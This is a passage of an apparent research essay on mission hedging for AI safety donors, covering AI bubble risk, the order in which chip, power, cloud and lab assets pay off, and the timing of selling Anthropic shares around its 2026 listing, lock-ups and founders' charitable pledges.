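Bernstein thinks a bubble is likely because the companies are spending far more than the revenue they can plausibly expect. In Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), a conversation from 12 November, Bernstein added a newer worry, that the companies first paid for data centres out of their own income but now increasingly borrow. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* that the economist Owen Lamont went from saying "not yet" in January to putting the chance of a bubble at 70 percent in November. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, Krugman (2026) thought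 the bubble was probably bursting, but said he was less sure than he had been about house prices 20 years earlier.

AI could also succeed while its makers earn little. In Wolfers and Vanek Smith's *Anthropic's IPO, Tech Outages, and Are We In A Bubble*, the economist Justin Wolfers pointed out that competition could make AI extremely useful and cheap. Jason Furman, another economist, noted in the conversation with Krugman that customers can switch chatbots far more easily than people could leave Google or Facebook. This is a worse problem for a mission hedger than an ordinary bubble, after which share prices may recover as the technology spreads. If competition keeps profits low, the shares may never pay for the safety work that the technology makes necessary.

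There is better evidence of a bubble in chips and data centres than in every company that uses AI. But correctly identifying a bubble wouldn't tell a donor when to sell. Klement drew that conclusion in *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon*, based on a newer study by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood of US shares that boomed and then collapsed.

### Donors with one big asset

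Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned in 2024 that a crash in AI shares would hurt AI safety as well as investors. Donors who hold AI shares might see their capital halve, since other investments would probably fall at the same time. He thought a crash was quite possible even if AI kept improving, since one could start if AI companies' revenue failed to double in a year. He also expected a crash to make people who had warned about AI look like alarmists, which would make new laws harder to pass.

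A fall in funding would reduce the value of safety groups' work by a smaller proportion, because they would cut their least useful work first. But groups can't easily shrink and grow again, because they would have to lay off trained staff, some of whom wouldn't come back when prices recovered.

The nearest precedent in the field is the FTX Future Fund, which FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues set up in February 2022 to work on the long-term future, including AI safety. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million. In November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and the exchange went bankrupt within days. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised.

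The bankruptcy estate also pursued recipients for money they had already received, which it said belonged to customers, and Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects in the field, agreed to repay about $27 million. Those repayments resulted from fraud, so an ordinary fall in share prices wouldn't cause them. The broken promises are more relevant here, because a donor can default on a promise after any crash. A group that hires staff because an Anthropic shareholder has promised a large gift takes the same risk.

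FTX also owned roughly 8 percent of Anthropic, bought for $500 million. The estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion because it had to pay creditors and couldn't wait. At Anthropic's value in December 2026, the stake would probably have been worth tens of billions, even after Anthropic had issued many more shares. Donors with debts or fixed commitments can also end up selling their best asset at a bad time.

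The David and Lucile Packard Foundation is a better example of a plain fall in prices. David Packard co-founded the computer maker Hewlett-Packard, and his foundation kept most of its money in shares of that company and its spinoff, Agilent. Hewlett-Packard's shares fell more than 80 percent between 2000 and 2002. The foundation's assets shrank from roughly $13 billion at the end of 1999 to less than $5 billion at the end of 2002, and it cut its grants by more than half and laid off staff.

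US law makes such cuts likely, because private foundations must pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year and many pay out little more. A foundation that pays out 5 percent spends $650 million a year when it has $13 billion and $250 million when it has $5 billion, even if its work is just as urgent. The Packard Foundation could tolerate this, because conservation and children's health still needed money ten years later. A foundation that had planned to spend most of its money on AI safety in 2002 and 2003 couldn't have made up the loss later.

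### When a crash matters least

Defenders of mission hedging can reasonably reply that if AI shares crash because AI has stalled, donors have less money but also more time. If a donor's holdings halve and the decisive period moves from 2029 to 2039, a return of 7 percent a year would bring the holdings almost back to their old level by then.

A crash caused by credit or interest rates can happen while the technology keeps improving. Higher rates push share prices down, and companies that depend on loans may have to stop building. Todd thought a 50 percent fall in AI shares might lengthen his estimate of the time to transformative AI by a couple of years. At a 7 percent annual return, holdings that had halved would recover to only 57 percent of their old value in two years.

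The year 2022 is a good test of what happens to AI safety funding when prices fall. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly, and Nvidia's shares fell by more than half. Meta's shares, a large part of the wealth behind Good Ventures, lost more than 70 percent of their value between September 2021 and early November 2022. FTX collapsed that month. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI began to attract more attention and money than ever. So several of AI safety's main sources of money were near their lowest point just before its work became much more urgent.

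Donors who could wait to sell recovered their losses quickly, and within two years Nvidia's shares were worth more than ten times their low. A credit crash therefore does less harm if the decisive period is long enough for prices to recover. It does the most harm in the last year or two of that period, when a donor has to sell at the low price or miss the deadline.

The falls in AI stocks in November 2026 look more like those of 2022 than like a sign of an AI slowdown. HeadTopics' *AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Rally Fades, Investors Await Fed Inflation Data* attributed the falls to worries about debt, regulation and Huang's exit, and added that high interest rates, partly due to the war with Iran, were making it harder to borrow for data centres. OpenAI's missed targets suggest that customers are buying AI more slowly than it had hoped, but that doesn't mean research has slowed. Bernstein argued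 that the bubble was deflating, but also wrote that AI was answering century-old questions in mathematics.

A long enough credit shortage could still slow the research itself, because training frontier models costs billions of dollars and labs raise much of that from investors. Limits on data centres could also slow it. A donor whose shares fell for either reason would get at least some extra time. But a lab can keep training on the chips it already has for a while after investors stop paying for more, so donors could lose their money well before AI progress slows.

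## Which AI-exposed assets pay off earliest?

A lab has to buy chips before it can train a model, and train the model before customers can pay to use it. Money from AI therefore tends to reach the suppliers of chips and electricity first, the labs next, and the companies that use AI last. Investors often buy shares before the money arrives, but since 2022 share prices have risen in roughly the same order.

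Donors with a deadline might prefer suppliers, at the start of this chain, but suppliers' sales depend on how fast their customers expand. Suppose data centres hold 100 units of chips and a fifth of them wear out each year. To increase capacity by 50 percent, the owners buy 70 units, 50 to expand and 20 as replacements. They now have 150. Growing by another 50 percent the next year would take 105 units, but growing by 20 percent would take only 60. In that case, chip sales fall by 14 percent from the year before even though total computing capacity is still growing. Suppliers' shares can therefore be the first to rise and also the first to fall, possibly before the decisive period ends.

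### Chip designers

Nvidia designs most of the chips that labs use to train and run their models. Its shares rose about half a year before its revenue did, but months after OpenAI's researchers had trained GPT-4. The researchers finished in August 2022, when the shares were still falling toward their October low. After ChatGPT came out at the end of November, the shares nearly doubled in six months while Nvidia's data-centre revenue barely grew. In May 2023 the company forecast quarterly sales about 50 percent above what analysts expected, and the shares rose 24 percent the next day.

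| Quarter ending in late October | Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Growth over the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $3.8 billion | – |
| 2023 | $14.5 billion | 279% |
| 2024 | $30.8 billion | 112% |
| 2025 | $51.2 billion | 66% |
| 2026 | $107.6 billion | 110% |

The 2025 figure comes from NVIDIA (2025) and the 2026 figure from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Data centres now bring in 93 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so its shares are almost entirely a bet on demand for AI chips, which isn't quite the same as AI progress.

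Chip sales can also come late if customers have nowhere to plug the chips in or governments ban exports. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the following quarter excludes data-centre computing chips for China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Some newer customers are also riskier. Sales to smaller AI clouds and other businesses grew 195 percent over the year, compared with 71 percent for the biggest cloud companies. Many small clouds borrow to buy chips, so these sales could stop quickly if they can no longer borrow.

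### Foundries and memory makers

Nvidia has to order its chips from TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), well before it can sell them, so TSMC gets paid early. TSMC's US-listed shares nevertheless rose less than Nvidia's in 2023, then rose about 90 percent in 2024 and more than 50 percent in 2025. TSMC also makes chips for phones and cars, which dilutes the effect of AI on its shares. A blockade of Taiwan would hurt shareholders badly, but it would probably also slow AI, so a donor who lost money that way would gain some time.

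Memory makers' shares jumped two years after Nvidia's. AI chips need fast memory stacked next to the processor, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large amounts. In 2023 these companies were losing money because the industry had built too much capacity for phones and PCs. Then demand from AI used up the spare capacity, and new factories take years to build. In 2025 Micron's shares rose about 240 percent and SK Hynix's about 270 percent. Shares of Sandisk, which makes storage chips, gained more than 500 percent after it became a separate company in February 2025, and more than doubled again in January 2026.

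Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, and Nvidia attributed the latest rise mainly to multi-year memory contracts. About $272 billion of that falls due by January 2028. Memory makers' profits might come early enough for a donor who expects the decisive period to end around then, though investors already know about the contracts. The usual risk for memory shares is a glut, which tends to come when factories started during a shortage all open at once.

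### Power suppliers and data-centre builders

Owners of power stations can gain as soon as buyers expect a shortage, because they already have capacity to sell. PJM, which runs the electricity grid for much of the eastern United States, including Virginia's data centres, holds auctions to make sure there will be enough power stations. In the July 2024 auction, the price rose to more than nine times its previous level. Shares in Vistra, which owns power stations in several US markets, rose about 258 percent that year.

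An asset's price can rise long before the asset earns more cash. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island. Shares in Constellation, which owns the reactor, rose 22 percent in a day, though the company needed years to restart it. A donor who held the shares could sell them at a gain without waiting for the restart. But power shares also fall when investors expect AI labs to need less computing. When DeepSeek's R1 model set off a fall in Nvidia's shares in January 2025, the power company Vistra lost 28 percent of its value in a day, more than Nvidia did.

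Companies that build data centres and rent them out have a harder time, because they have to borrow and build before they can collect rent. Oracle's shares rose 36 percent on one day in September 2025 after it announced huge contracts with AI companies, but they had lost all of that gain by December 2026. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), that some of its suppliers depend on outside loans. If the loans become scarce or expensive, the promised computers may arrive late or not at all.

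### Cloud companies

Cloud companies make money from the labs by renting them computers and, in several cases, by owning part of them. Amazon and Google together hold about 28.4 percent of Anthropic, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big*. Amazon's accounts for the second quarter of 2026 record a gain of about $50.5 billion on its Anthropic shares, as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

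That is only about 2 percent of Amazon's value. Amazon's shares rose about 5 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's price more than doubled between March and September of that year. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, gained about 65 percent in 2025. Shares in such large companies move for many reasons, and a donor who buys them for exposure to one lab also gets a lot of exposure to online shopping and advertising.

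Payments for computing also take years to arrive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz quotes figures for what Anthropic has promised to pay whether or not it uses the capacity: $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft. The cloud companies spend their own money on buildings and chips first. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon and Google would lose on both the contracts and their Anthropic shares.

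### Anthropic's price from 2021 to the listing

Frontier labs are third or fourth in the chain if we count revenue, but investors paid for that revenue years in advance. The table shows the price outside investors paid per Anthropic share in the main funding rounds and at the listing, adjusted for the ten-for-one split in September 2026.

| Date | Price per share | Rise from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
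| May 2021 | $0.26 | – |
| May 2023 | $1.12 | 4.4-fold |
| October 2023 | $3.00 | 2.7-fold |
| March 2025 | $5.61 | 1.9-fold |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | 2.5-fold |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | 1.8-fold |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | 2.3-fold |
| November 2026 (listing) | $83.00 | 1.4-fold |

Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a marketplace for private shares, lists the old prices, starting with $2.57 in 2021. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German article about the listing, gives the new prices, which match Forge's divided by ten. The prospectus is consistent with both. Using it, the data firm Fiscal.ai calculated that existing shareholders had paid an average of $11.49 a share. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, which at $11.49 a share comes to 12.3 billion shares, almost exactly the number that existed before the listing.

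The table omits Forge's price for Anthropic's 2022 round because it conflicts with the reported size of the round. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, reports that the round, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, raised $580 million at a $3 billion valuation. Forge's share price and share count imply that it raised $981.5 million. The buyers probably paid closer to 66 cents a share than Forge's $1.12.

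The share price rose 323-fold from the first round to the listing. Valuations overstate the gain. Forge puts the company at $623 million in 2021 and $965 billion in May 2026, a 1,550-fold rise, but the share price rose only 229-fold between those dates. The rest of the increase in valuation belongs to people who received or bought new shares later.

Investors valued Anthropic highly well before it had much revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives revenue of $41 million for 2023, and by that October buyers valued the company at more than 350 times that amount. Annualised revenue then grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026, while the share price rose only 15-fold between March 2025 and the listing. But a donor who owned Anthropic shares in 2023 could make little use of the early gain, because there were few chances to sell.

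From October 2023 to September 2025, Nvidia's share price rose almost as much as Anthropic's, a little over fourfold compared with 4.7-fold. Nvidia is publicly listed, so its shareholders could have sold on any trading day. Anthropic pulled ahead only afterwards, when its price rose almost sixfold in 14 months.

Private prices also move in jumps, so the date of a sale matters a great deal. Anthropic let holders sell at $25.91 a share in a tender offer in April 2026, and about a month later new investors paid $58.90. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) calculates from a footnote about matched staff donations that the board valued a share at about $71.43 at the end of September. On 9 October the price on a private market was $85.10. Some of the gap between the last two figures is a discount the board applied because holders couldn't freely sell.

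In a mid-2026 estimate, Anthropic grows from just under 0.3 percent of the world's wealth to an expected 13 percent by the time of superintelligence. If new shares halve each holder's stake, the gain is about 22-fold, against 15-fold for the average AI investment. Gains from the last year might come too late to spend. Price competition between labs, a shortage of computers or a pause in training could also delay the gain. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, so most of the value of its shares still depends on other investors' hopes for the company.

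### Companies that use AI, land and commodities

A company that uses AI gains only after it has reorganised its work. American factories could buy electricity from the 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David argued that it did little for their productivity until the 1920s, when owners had rebuilt the factories around electric motors. AI may spread faster, but competition will still limit profits. If every insurer can process claims for half the cost, customers will get most of the saving. Some users and software sellers may end up worse off. In February 2026 Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, lost about a sixth of its value in a day after Anthropic released tools for legal work.

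Land and raw materials could become very valuable if AI made human work cheap, since AI can't copy a hectare of land. But AI would first have to transform the physical economy, which would take robots and factories. AI has barely affected commodity prices so far. A data centre uses about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, so building 20 gigawatts of new ones a year would take 540,000 tonnes, about 2 percent of world demand. Land prices would reflect an intelligence explosion too late for most safety donors.

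Bets on higher interest rates could pay off sooner, because they only require investors to change their minds. But they have earned little so far, and good AI news may not help them.

### How closely AI shares follow AI progress

An asset that pays early is still a poor hedge if its price has little to do with AI progress. An analysis from spring 2022 tried to measure this link to work out whether an AI safety donor with some money to move should put it into AI shares or into a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. The answer depended mostly on how much AI progress varies from year to year, since steady progress leaves little to hedge, and on how strongly the shares are correlated with that progress.

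Nobody can measure AI progress directly, so the analysis used three proxies:

- **Industry revenue.** The revenue of 66 US industries from 1973 to 2013 varied by 18 to 20 percent a year. This proxy assumes that AI will behave like other industries.
- **Benchmark scores.** Results on tests of machine-learning systems from 1985 to 2019 gave 15 percent.
- **Forecasts.** The analysis took Metaculus forecasts of the date of AGI and divided one by the number of years left, as a rough yearly rate of progress. That rate varied by 4 percent as the group's forecast changed over time, and by 9 percent between individual forecasters.

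The correlations were weak. An industry's shares had a correlation of about 0.2 with its revenue, and close to zero after subtracting the movement of the whole market. An index of semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with the benchmark results, compared with 0.15 for the S&P 500. Its correlation with the size of the largest models, measured in parameters, was 0.52, compared with 0.50 for the S&P 500. The analysis estimated a correlation of at most 0.3 for a simple portfolio of AI shares and at most 0.5 for a clever one.

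The next table shows the correlation at which AI shares became a better choice than a mix of global shares and bonds.

| Yearly variation in AI progress | Correlation needed |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Under 10% | More than was plausible |

The global mix was hard to beat because the donor could borrow to invest more in it. The analysis assumed that AI shares would return 7 percent a year with a volatility of 25 percent, and that the global mix would return 5 percent with a volatility of 9 percent. But a donor who borrowed at 2 percent to raise the mix's volatility to 25 percent would earn about 10.3 percent. AI shares did worse in every case when the alternative was a more optimistic portfolio. They also did worse in a version where the donor's money keeps growing until AGI arrives. The author was 70 percent confident that safety donors shouldn't move more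 money into AI shares as a hedge.

Several of these inputs are now out of date. In 2022 AI was a small part of Google's business and no frontier lab was publicly listed, while a donor can now own Anthropic shares directly. The benchmark data ended three years before ChatGPT's release, and Metaculus forecasters were expecting AGI in about 22 years. The assumed volatility of 25 percent also looks low for chip shares after their boom and crash in 2026.

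The variation in AI progress may be higher too. The revenue proxy, applied to the yearly figures above for Nvidia's data centres, gives 35 percent, far above the old range. Most of that comes from the 2023 surge, and the three years since give only 14 percent. This is about what we'd expect if AI revenue grows fairly steadily and occasionally leaps. The author allowed for such a leap shortly before AGI, provided it came early enough to be useful.

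The correlation may have risen, since AI companies are now much purer bets on AI, but events in 2025 and 2026 don't suggest it is close to 1. Nvidia fell when R1 made progress look cheaper. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the lab would delay training its next large model by six weeks, and its shares rose almost 16 percent that day. Other news helped, including a place in the MSCI world indexes, but a hedge against fast progress shouldn't rise sharply on the day a lab slows down. On 4 December Anthropic closed at a record $126.00 while Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft fell on reports about OpenAI's revenue, according to a second *Anthropic Aktie* article. A donor therefore needs several kinds of AI asset, because any single one may fall when the money is needed.

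### What AI funds have earned

Some investors have done far better than the 7 percent a year in the 2022 analysis. Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund reportedly gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of 2025, against about 6 percent for the S&P 500. Two such half-years would slightly more than double an investor's money, which is less than half the fivefold yearly growth that one safety donor more recently attributed to the fund. The fund has existed only since 2024 and has bet heavily on power, data centres and chips during a boom in all of them.

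The venture funds that backed Anthropic had much longer to wait for their money. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO is a win for venture* reports what several had invested and what their stakes were worth at the offering price:

| Fund | Invested | Value at $83 a share | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Menlo Ventures | more than $1 billion | about $23 billion | up to 23 |
| Lightspeed | about $3.5 billion | about $25 billion | 7 |
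| Iconiq | more than $6 billion | about $25 billion | 4 |

The funds that put in the most earned the smallest multiples, largely because Anthropic needed much less money when its valuation was low. Its first round raised about $125 million. A foundation with $10 billion could have bought every share on offer in 2021 and still had almost all of its money left. Iconiq could have earned more by investing at $5.61 a share, but it passed on that round and led the next one at $14.10.

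The same problem limits hedge funds, as critics of the 400-fold estimate pointed out. A fund that started with $1.5 billion and grew fivefold a year would have $940 billion after four years, about Anthropic's valuation in May 2026. Long before then, its purchases would push up the prices of the shares it was buying. At a 400-fold return, $100 billion would become $40 trillion, more than the US economy produces in a year. A donor with $1 million can reasonably hope to match a good fund, but donors who together hold tens of billions should expect a return much closer to the average for AI companies.

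The table shows when each type of asset has paid off so far. "Same day" assumes that the holder owns listed shares and isn't selling billions of dollars' worth.

| Asset type | When it moved | How fast a holder can sell | What could make it late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip designers | From early 2023, within months of ChatGPT | Same day | Too few data centres to put chips in; export bans; cheaper training |
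| Foundries | Mostly 2024 and 2025 | Same day | Conflict over Taiwan; slow factory building |
| Memory makers | 2025 and early 2026 | Same day | A glut when new factories open |
| Power suppliers | 2024 and 2025 | Same day | Slow grid connections; price limits set by regulators |
| Data-centre builders that borrow | 2025, with large falls since | Same day | Lenders pulling out; tenants who can't pay |
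| Cloud companies | 2023 to 2025, unevenly | Same day | Years of spending before the rent arrives; other businesses diluting the gain |
| Frontier labs | On paper from 2021, fastest since March 2025 | Months or years before a listing, and in stages after it | Limits on sales; price competition; pauses in training |
| Companies that use AI | No broad rise yet | Same day | Slow reorganisation; savings going to customers |
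| Commodities | Little effect from AI so far | Same day through futures | Demand from AI staying small next to other uses |
| Land | No clear effect from AI so far | Months | Physical growth coming after the decisive period |
| Bets on higher interest rates | Slowly, since 2022 | Same day | Investors doubting explosive growth; more demand for safe bonds |

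## When can holders of private lab shares sell?

Someone who wants to sell shares in a private lab needs the lab's permission and a willing buyer, and may wait years for both. Most of Anthropic's staff and early investors had no public market for their shares until 19 November 2026, when the company listed on Nasdaq, and they still can't sell most of them.

### Selling before a listing

Staff have to earn their shares before they can sell them. A lab usually promises a new employee shares, or options to buy shares cheaply, that vest (become the employee's own) gradually over four years. Someone who leaves after two years typically keeps about half. An employee with options also has to pay for the shares, and may owe tax on them before they can be sold.

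Owning the shares doesn't give the employee a right to sell them. In most private companies the board can refuse a transfer, and the company usually has a right of first refusal, which lets it buy the shares at the price an outsider has offered. That right discourages outsiders, who may spend weeks agreeing a price and then lose the shares to the company.

A secondary sale, in which one holder sells existing private shares to another, depends on the company even when it is neither buyer nor seller. Forge won't arrange a sale of any private company's shares without that company's explicit approval.

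Some buyers pool their money in a vehicle, a small company set up to hold one block of a lab's shares. The lab then has one new shareholder instead of fifty, which makes consent easier to get. But the manager charges a fee, and some vehicles own only a stake in another vehicle, which charges its own fee. Anthropic's warnings about unapproved sales cover both its stock and interests in its stock, so a buyer several layers down may have paid for nothing. Careful buyers either stay away or offer less, so a donor who needs $50 million for grants this month can't count on them.

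### Tender offers

A tender offer avoids the problem of consent because the company organises it. The company decides the price, who may take part and how much each person may sell.

Anthropic bought back shares from current and former staff in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, those with at least two years' service could sell up to 20 percent of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each. Anthropic bought the shares at its March valuation of $61.5 billion and expected to spend several hundred million dollars. The dollar limit was the tighter one for anyone with more than $10 million in shares, so someone with $50 million could sell only 4 percent.

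An employee who sold the full $2 million at $5.61 a share gave up shares worth about $29.6 million at the listing price. Selling would have done more good than holding only if a dollar in May 2025 did almost 15 times as much good as a dollar in November 2026. Nobody knew in May 2025 that the price would rise so far, or when the next chance to sell would come. It came in April 2026, at $25.91 a share.

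In OpenAI's best-known sale, which was larger, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion. The company had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, and reportedly let each person sell up to $30 million, three times the earlier limit. As in Anthropic's 2026 offer, staff sold less than they were allowed to. Many of them could have sold more shares to fund donations that year without reaching the limits.

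Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, has a policy of investing in startups, including AI labs, and giving the proceeds to AI safety. In an online discussion before the listing, someone asked whether he had taken any profit out of Anthropic and whether he could before it was too late. He replied that "illiquidity is a big constraint to my philanthropy" and that the policy doesn't work very well if timelines are very short. His grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which handles about half of his giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He named illiquidity and the price of cryptocurrency among the reasons they weren't higher.

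Tallinn still defended the policy with the usual case for mission hedging, and his concession was only about the access lag. Most tender offers are for staff, so early investors may have to wait for a listing before they can sell.

### How long a listing takes

A lab can't list its shares at short notice. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had hired a law firm to prepare a listing for the following year, according to Patria.cz's *Anthropic plánuje v příštím roce IPO*. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its registration statement, called an S-1, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Anthropic (2026) warned that month that the listing depended on market conditions. It published the S-1 on 26 October, and trading began 24 days later, about a year after it hired the lawyers.

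OpenAI's shareholders are still waiting for a listing. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November 2025 that one wasn't in the company's near-term plans. By June 2026 OpenAI had submitted its own confidential draft, but said "it may be a while", as quoted by AllMind. It has since put the listing off until 2027. One of its reasons was growing doubt about the safety of AI models, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Anthropic überflügelt bei Börsengang SpaceX-Erlös* (2026).

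The fears that delayed the listing also make safety work more urgent, so a mission hedger may have to wait longest for the money when it is most needed. The OpenAI Foundation faces the same delay. Its 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025, but until OpenAI lists, the foundation can turn that stake into grants only by finding private buyers.

### Anthropic's staged lock-up

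A listing mostly raises money for the company, not for its shareholders. According to Anthropic (2026), its offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each. Existing holders sold only 23.6 million of these, receiving about $2 billion of the $81.3 billion raised. The banks that ran the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, all newly issued by Anthropic.

Dario Amodei sold about 3.4 million shares for $280 million, according to *Anthropic Aktie*. That was about 1.4 percent of his holding and a seventh of all the shares existing holders sold. Anthropic has seven co-founders, so each probably sold the same amount. Even a sale this small was unusual for 2026. Existing holders sold nothing in the listings of SpaceX and the chipmaker Cerebras, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

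Everyone else with old shares is subject to a lock-up, an agreement that bars existing holders from selling for a set time after a listing. It usually lasts 180 days. Anthropic replaced the single end date with a long series of releases:

| Date | Who benefits | Most shares released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | Staff, up to 10% of their shares | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | Investors with less than 0.5% of the company | 303 million |
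| 5 January 2027 | Mainly the same investors | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Mainly the same investors | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Mainly the same investors | 353 million |
| Second trading day after the 2026 annual results | Staff, another 35%, and other holders | 1.7 billion |
| Five dates over the next ten weeks | Various holders | 474 million each |
| After the first-quarter results, by 17 May 2027 at the latest | Founders, up to 29%, and other holders | 3.0 billion |
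| Four dates, up to 76 days after those results | Various holders | 449 million each |
| After the second-quarter results | Various holders | 562 million |
| Five dates, up to 83 days after those results | Various holders | 505 million each |
| After the third-quarter results, by 18 November 2027 at the latest | Founders and the largest holders | 1.9 billion |

The dated releases and the 3.0 billion in May come from *Anthropic Aktie*. The smaller releases after each set of results come from Financial Express, which used an earlier version of the prospectus, so the final numbers may differ slightly. Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, an amendment from the day before the pricing, still listed the offering as 825 million shares.

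These are upper limits, and nobody has to sell. They add up to about 15.5 billion shares, more than the 12.3 billion that existed before the listing, probably because they include options and shares that staff have yet to receive. By this count, holders will be able to sell at most 37 percent of the total before the May release and 56 percent after it. Gulf News gives only 22 percent for early May, which seems to leave out the five releases in the ten weeks after the annual results.

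This arrangement was unusually good for staff. They could sell about $26 billion of shares on the first day, while the company's venture-capital backers couldn't sell their old stakes, according to Hindustan Times' *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut*. The sales probably contributed to the fall in the share price that followed. They also allowed employees to fund safety groups in December.

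Half a percent of Anthropic is about 85 million shares, worth $7 billion at the offer price, so an investor can hold billions of dollars in stock and still be below the 0.5 percent line. Shares cost 26 cents in the first round, so anyone who invested more than about $22 million then and kept every share is probably above the line now. Contracts restrict sales by these large holders for up to 365 days, with some earlier windows for selling. The few safety donors who invested large sums in 2021 may therefore be among the last to get their money.

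US securities law also delays sales. Many staff at private companies receive shares under an exemption called Rule 701. According to *Shares eligible for future sale*, a model prospectus from the law firm Cooley, holders who sell under this rule must wait until 90 days after the date of the company's prospectus. Companies can avoid this wait for shares they issue under a staff plan by registering them, which takes effect on filing, but the lock-up still applies.

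Large holders also have to consider the price. The May release alone covers about 2.7 times as many shares as Anthropic and its founders sold in the listing. If holders whose shares are released first sell a lot, those whose shares are released last will get a lower price. The market strategist Michael Kramer compared the schedule to that of Cerebras, whose shares fell in late September as its lock-up ended in stages. But investors have known Anthropic's dates since the prospectus came out, so the price may already reflect much of the expected selling.

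### Trading plans after the lock-up

Staff still can't sell freely after the lock-up. Mint reports that after the first two releases, most Anthropic employees will have to sell through a 10b5-1 plan, named after an SEC rule. This is a written agreement that sets the number of shares, the price and the date of sale in advance. The SEC requires at least 30 days between making a plan and the first sale, and longer for directors and senior officers. Anthropic is extending the wait to 60 days for many employees. They can set up a plan only during a five-day window around each quarter's results.

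Companies usually impose this rule only on senior managers. It protects employees against charges of insider trading and lets Anthropic's leaders talk to staff about sensitive matters. It also delays sales after staff learn something new. A researcher who sees a large jump in capabilities the day before a window opens will wait about two months to sell. If she sees it the day after the window closes, she will wait nearly three months for the next window, then another two months to sell.

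Suppose the donor with $100 million, whose shares rise tenfold a year before the decisive period ends, has to sell through such a plan. With a six-month spending lag and a limit of $50 million a month, a two-month wait leaves time for $200 million of useful grants, and a five-month wait leaves time for $50 million.

Employees who intend to give can shorten this wait by writing the plan before the price rises. The plan can name a price, so an employee might commit in February to selling 100,000 shares if the price passes $250. If AI progress pushes it past $250 in August, the shares are sold automatically, without a new window or another 60-day wait. But employees have to guess the price and the number of shares in advance, and if they set the price too high, no shares are sold.

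### What founders and staff have promised

News reports value the founders' pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares at $112 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder at the end of September, or 1.7 billion in total. Those shares are worth about $141 billion at the offer price, and 80 percent of that is roughly the reported $112 billion.

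Nobody can enforce those pledges. In its S-1, Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026). The founders haven't decided on the timing, amounts or recipients. They also have the longest lock-up. If they donated everything they could transfer after the first-quarter results, worth about $40 billion at the offer price, they would have fulfilled only 36 percent of their pledges by then.

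Anthropic matches staff pledges, adding three shares for each one that longer-serving employees give and one for each that newer employees give. It had reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The matching shares are non-voting Class N stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that these shares generally become ordinary Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity can sell them on the exchange.

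Anthropic's donation match strengthens the case for waiting. An employee who sells a share in a tender offer and gives away the cash apparently gets no match, because Anthropic matches gifts of shares. If an employee who qualifies for the higher rate gives the share itself, charity receives four shares. The price multiple at which waiting breaks even is therefore a quarter of what it would be without the match. Suppose a dollar given later does half as much good and has an 80 percent chance of arriving in time. Without the match, the share price must rise 2.5-fold for waiting to break even. With it, waiting breaks even at 0.625 times the current price, so waiting is better even if the price falls by a third.

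Pledging also brings influence. Anthropic created another type of stock, Class E, that lets employees vote on a few special matters. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as giving out these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity. Employees thus have two reasons to pledge that are unrelated to how soon anyone receives the money.

### The $156 billion estimate

The news site TechCrunch estimated that the listing could direct about $156 billion to charity, as relayed by UA.News. The estimate uses a price of about $95 a share and has three parts:

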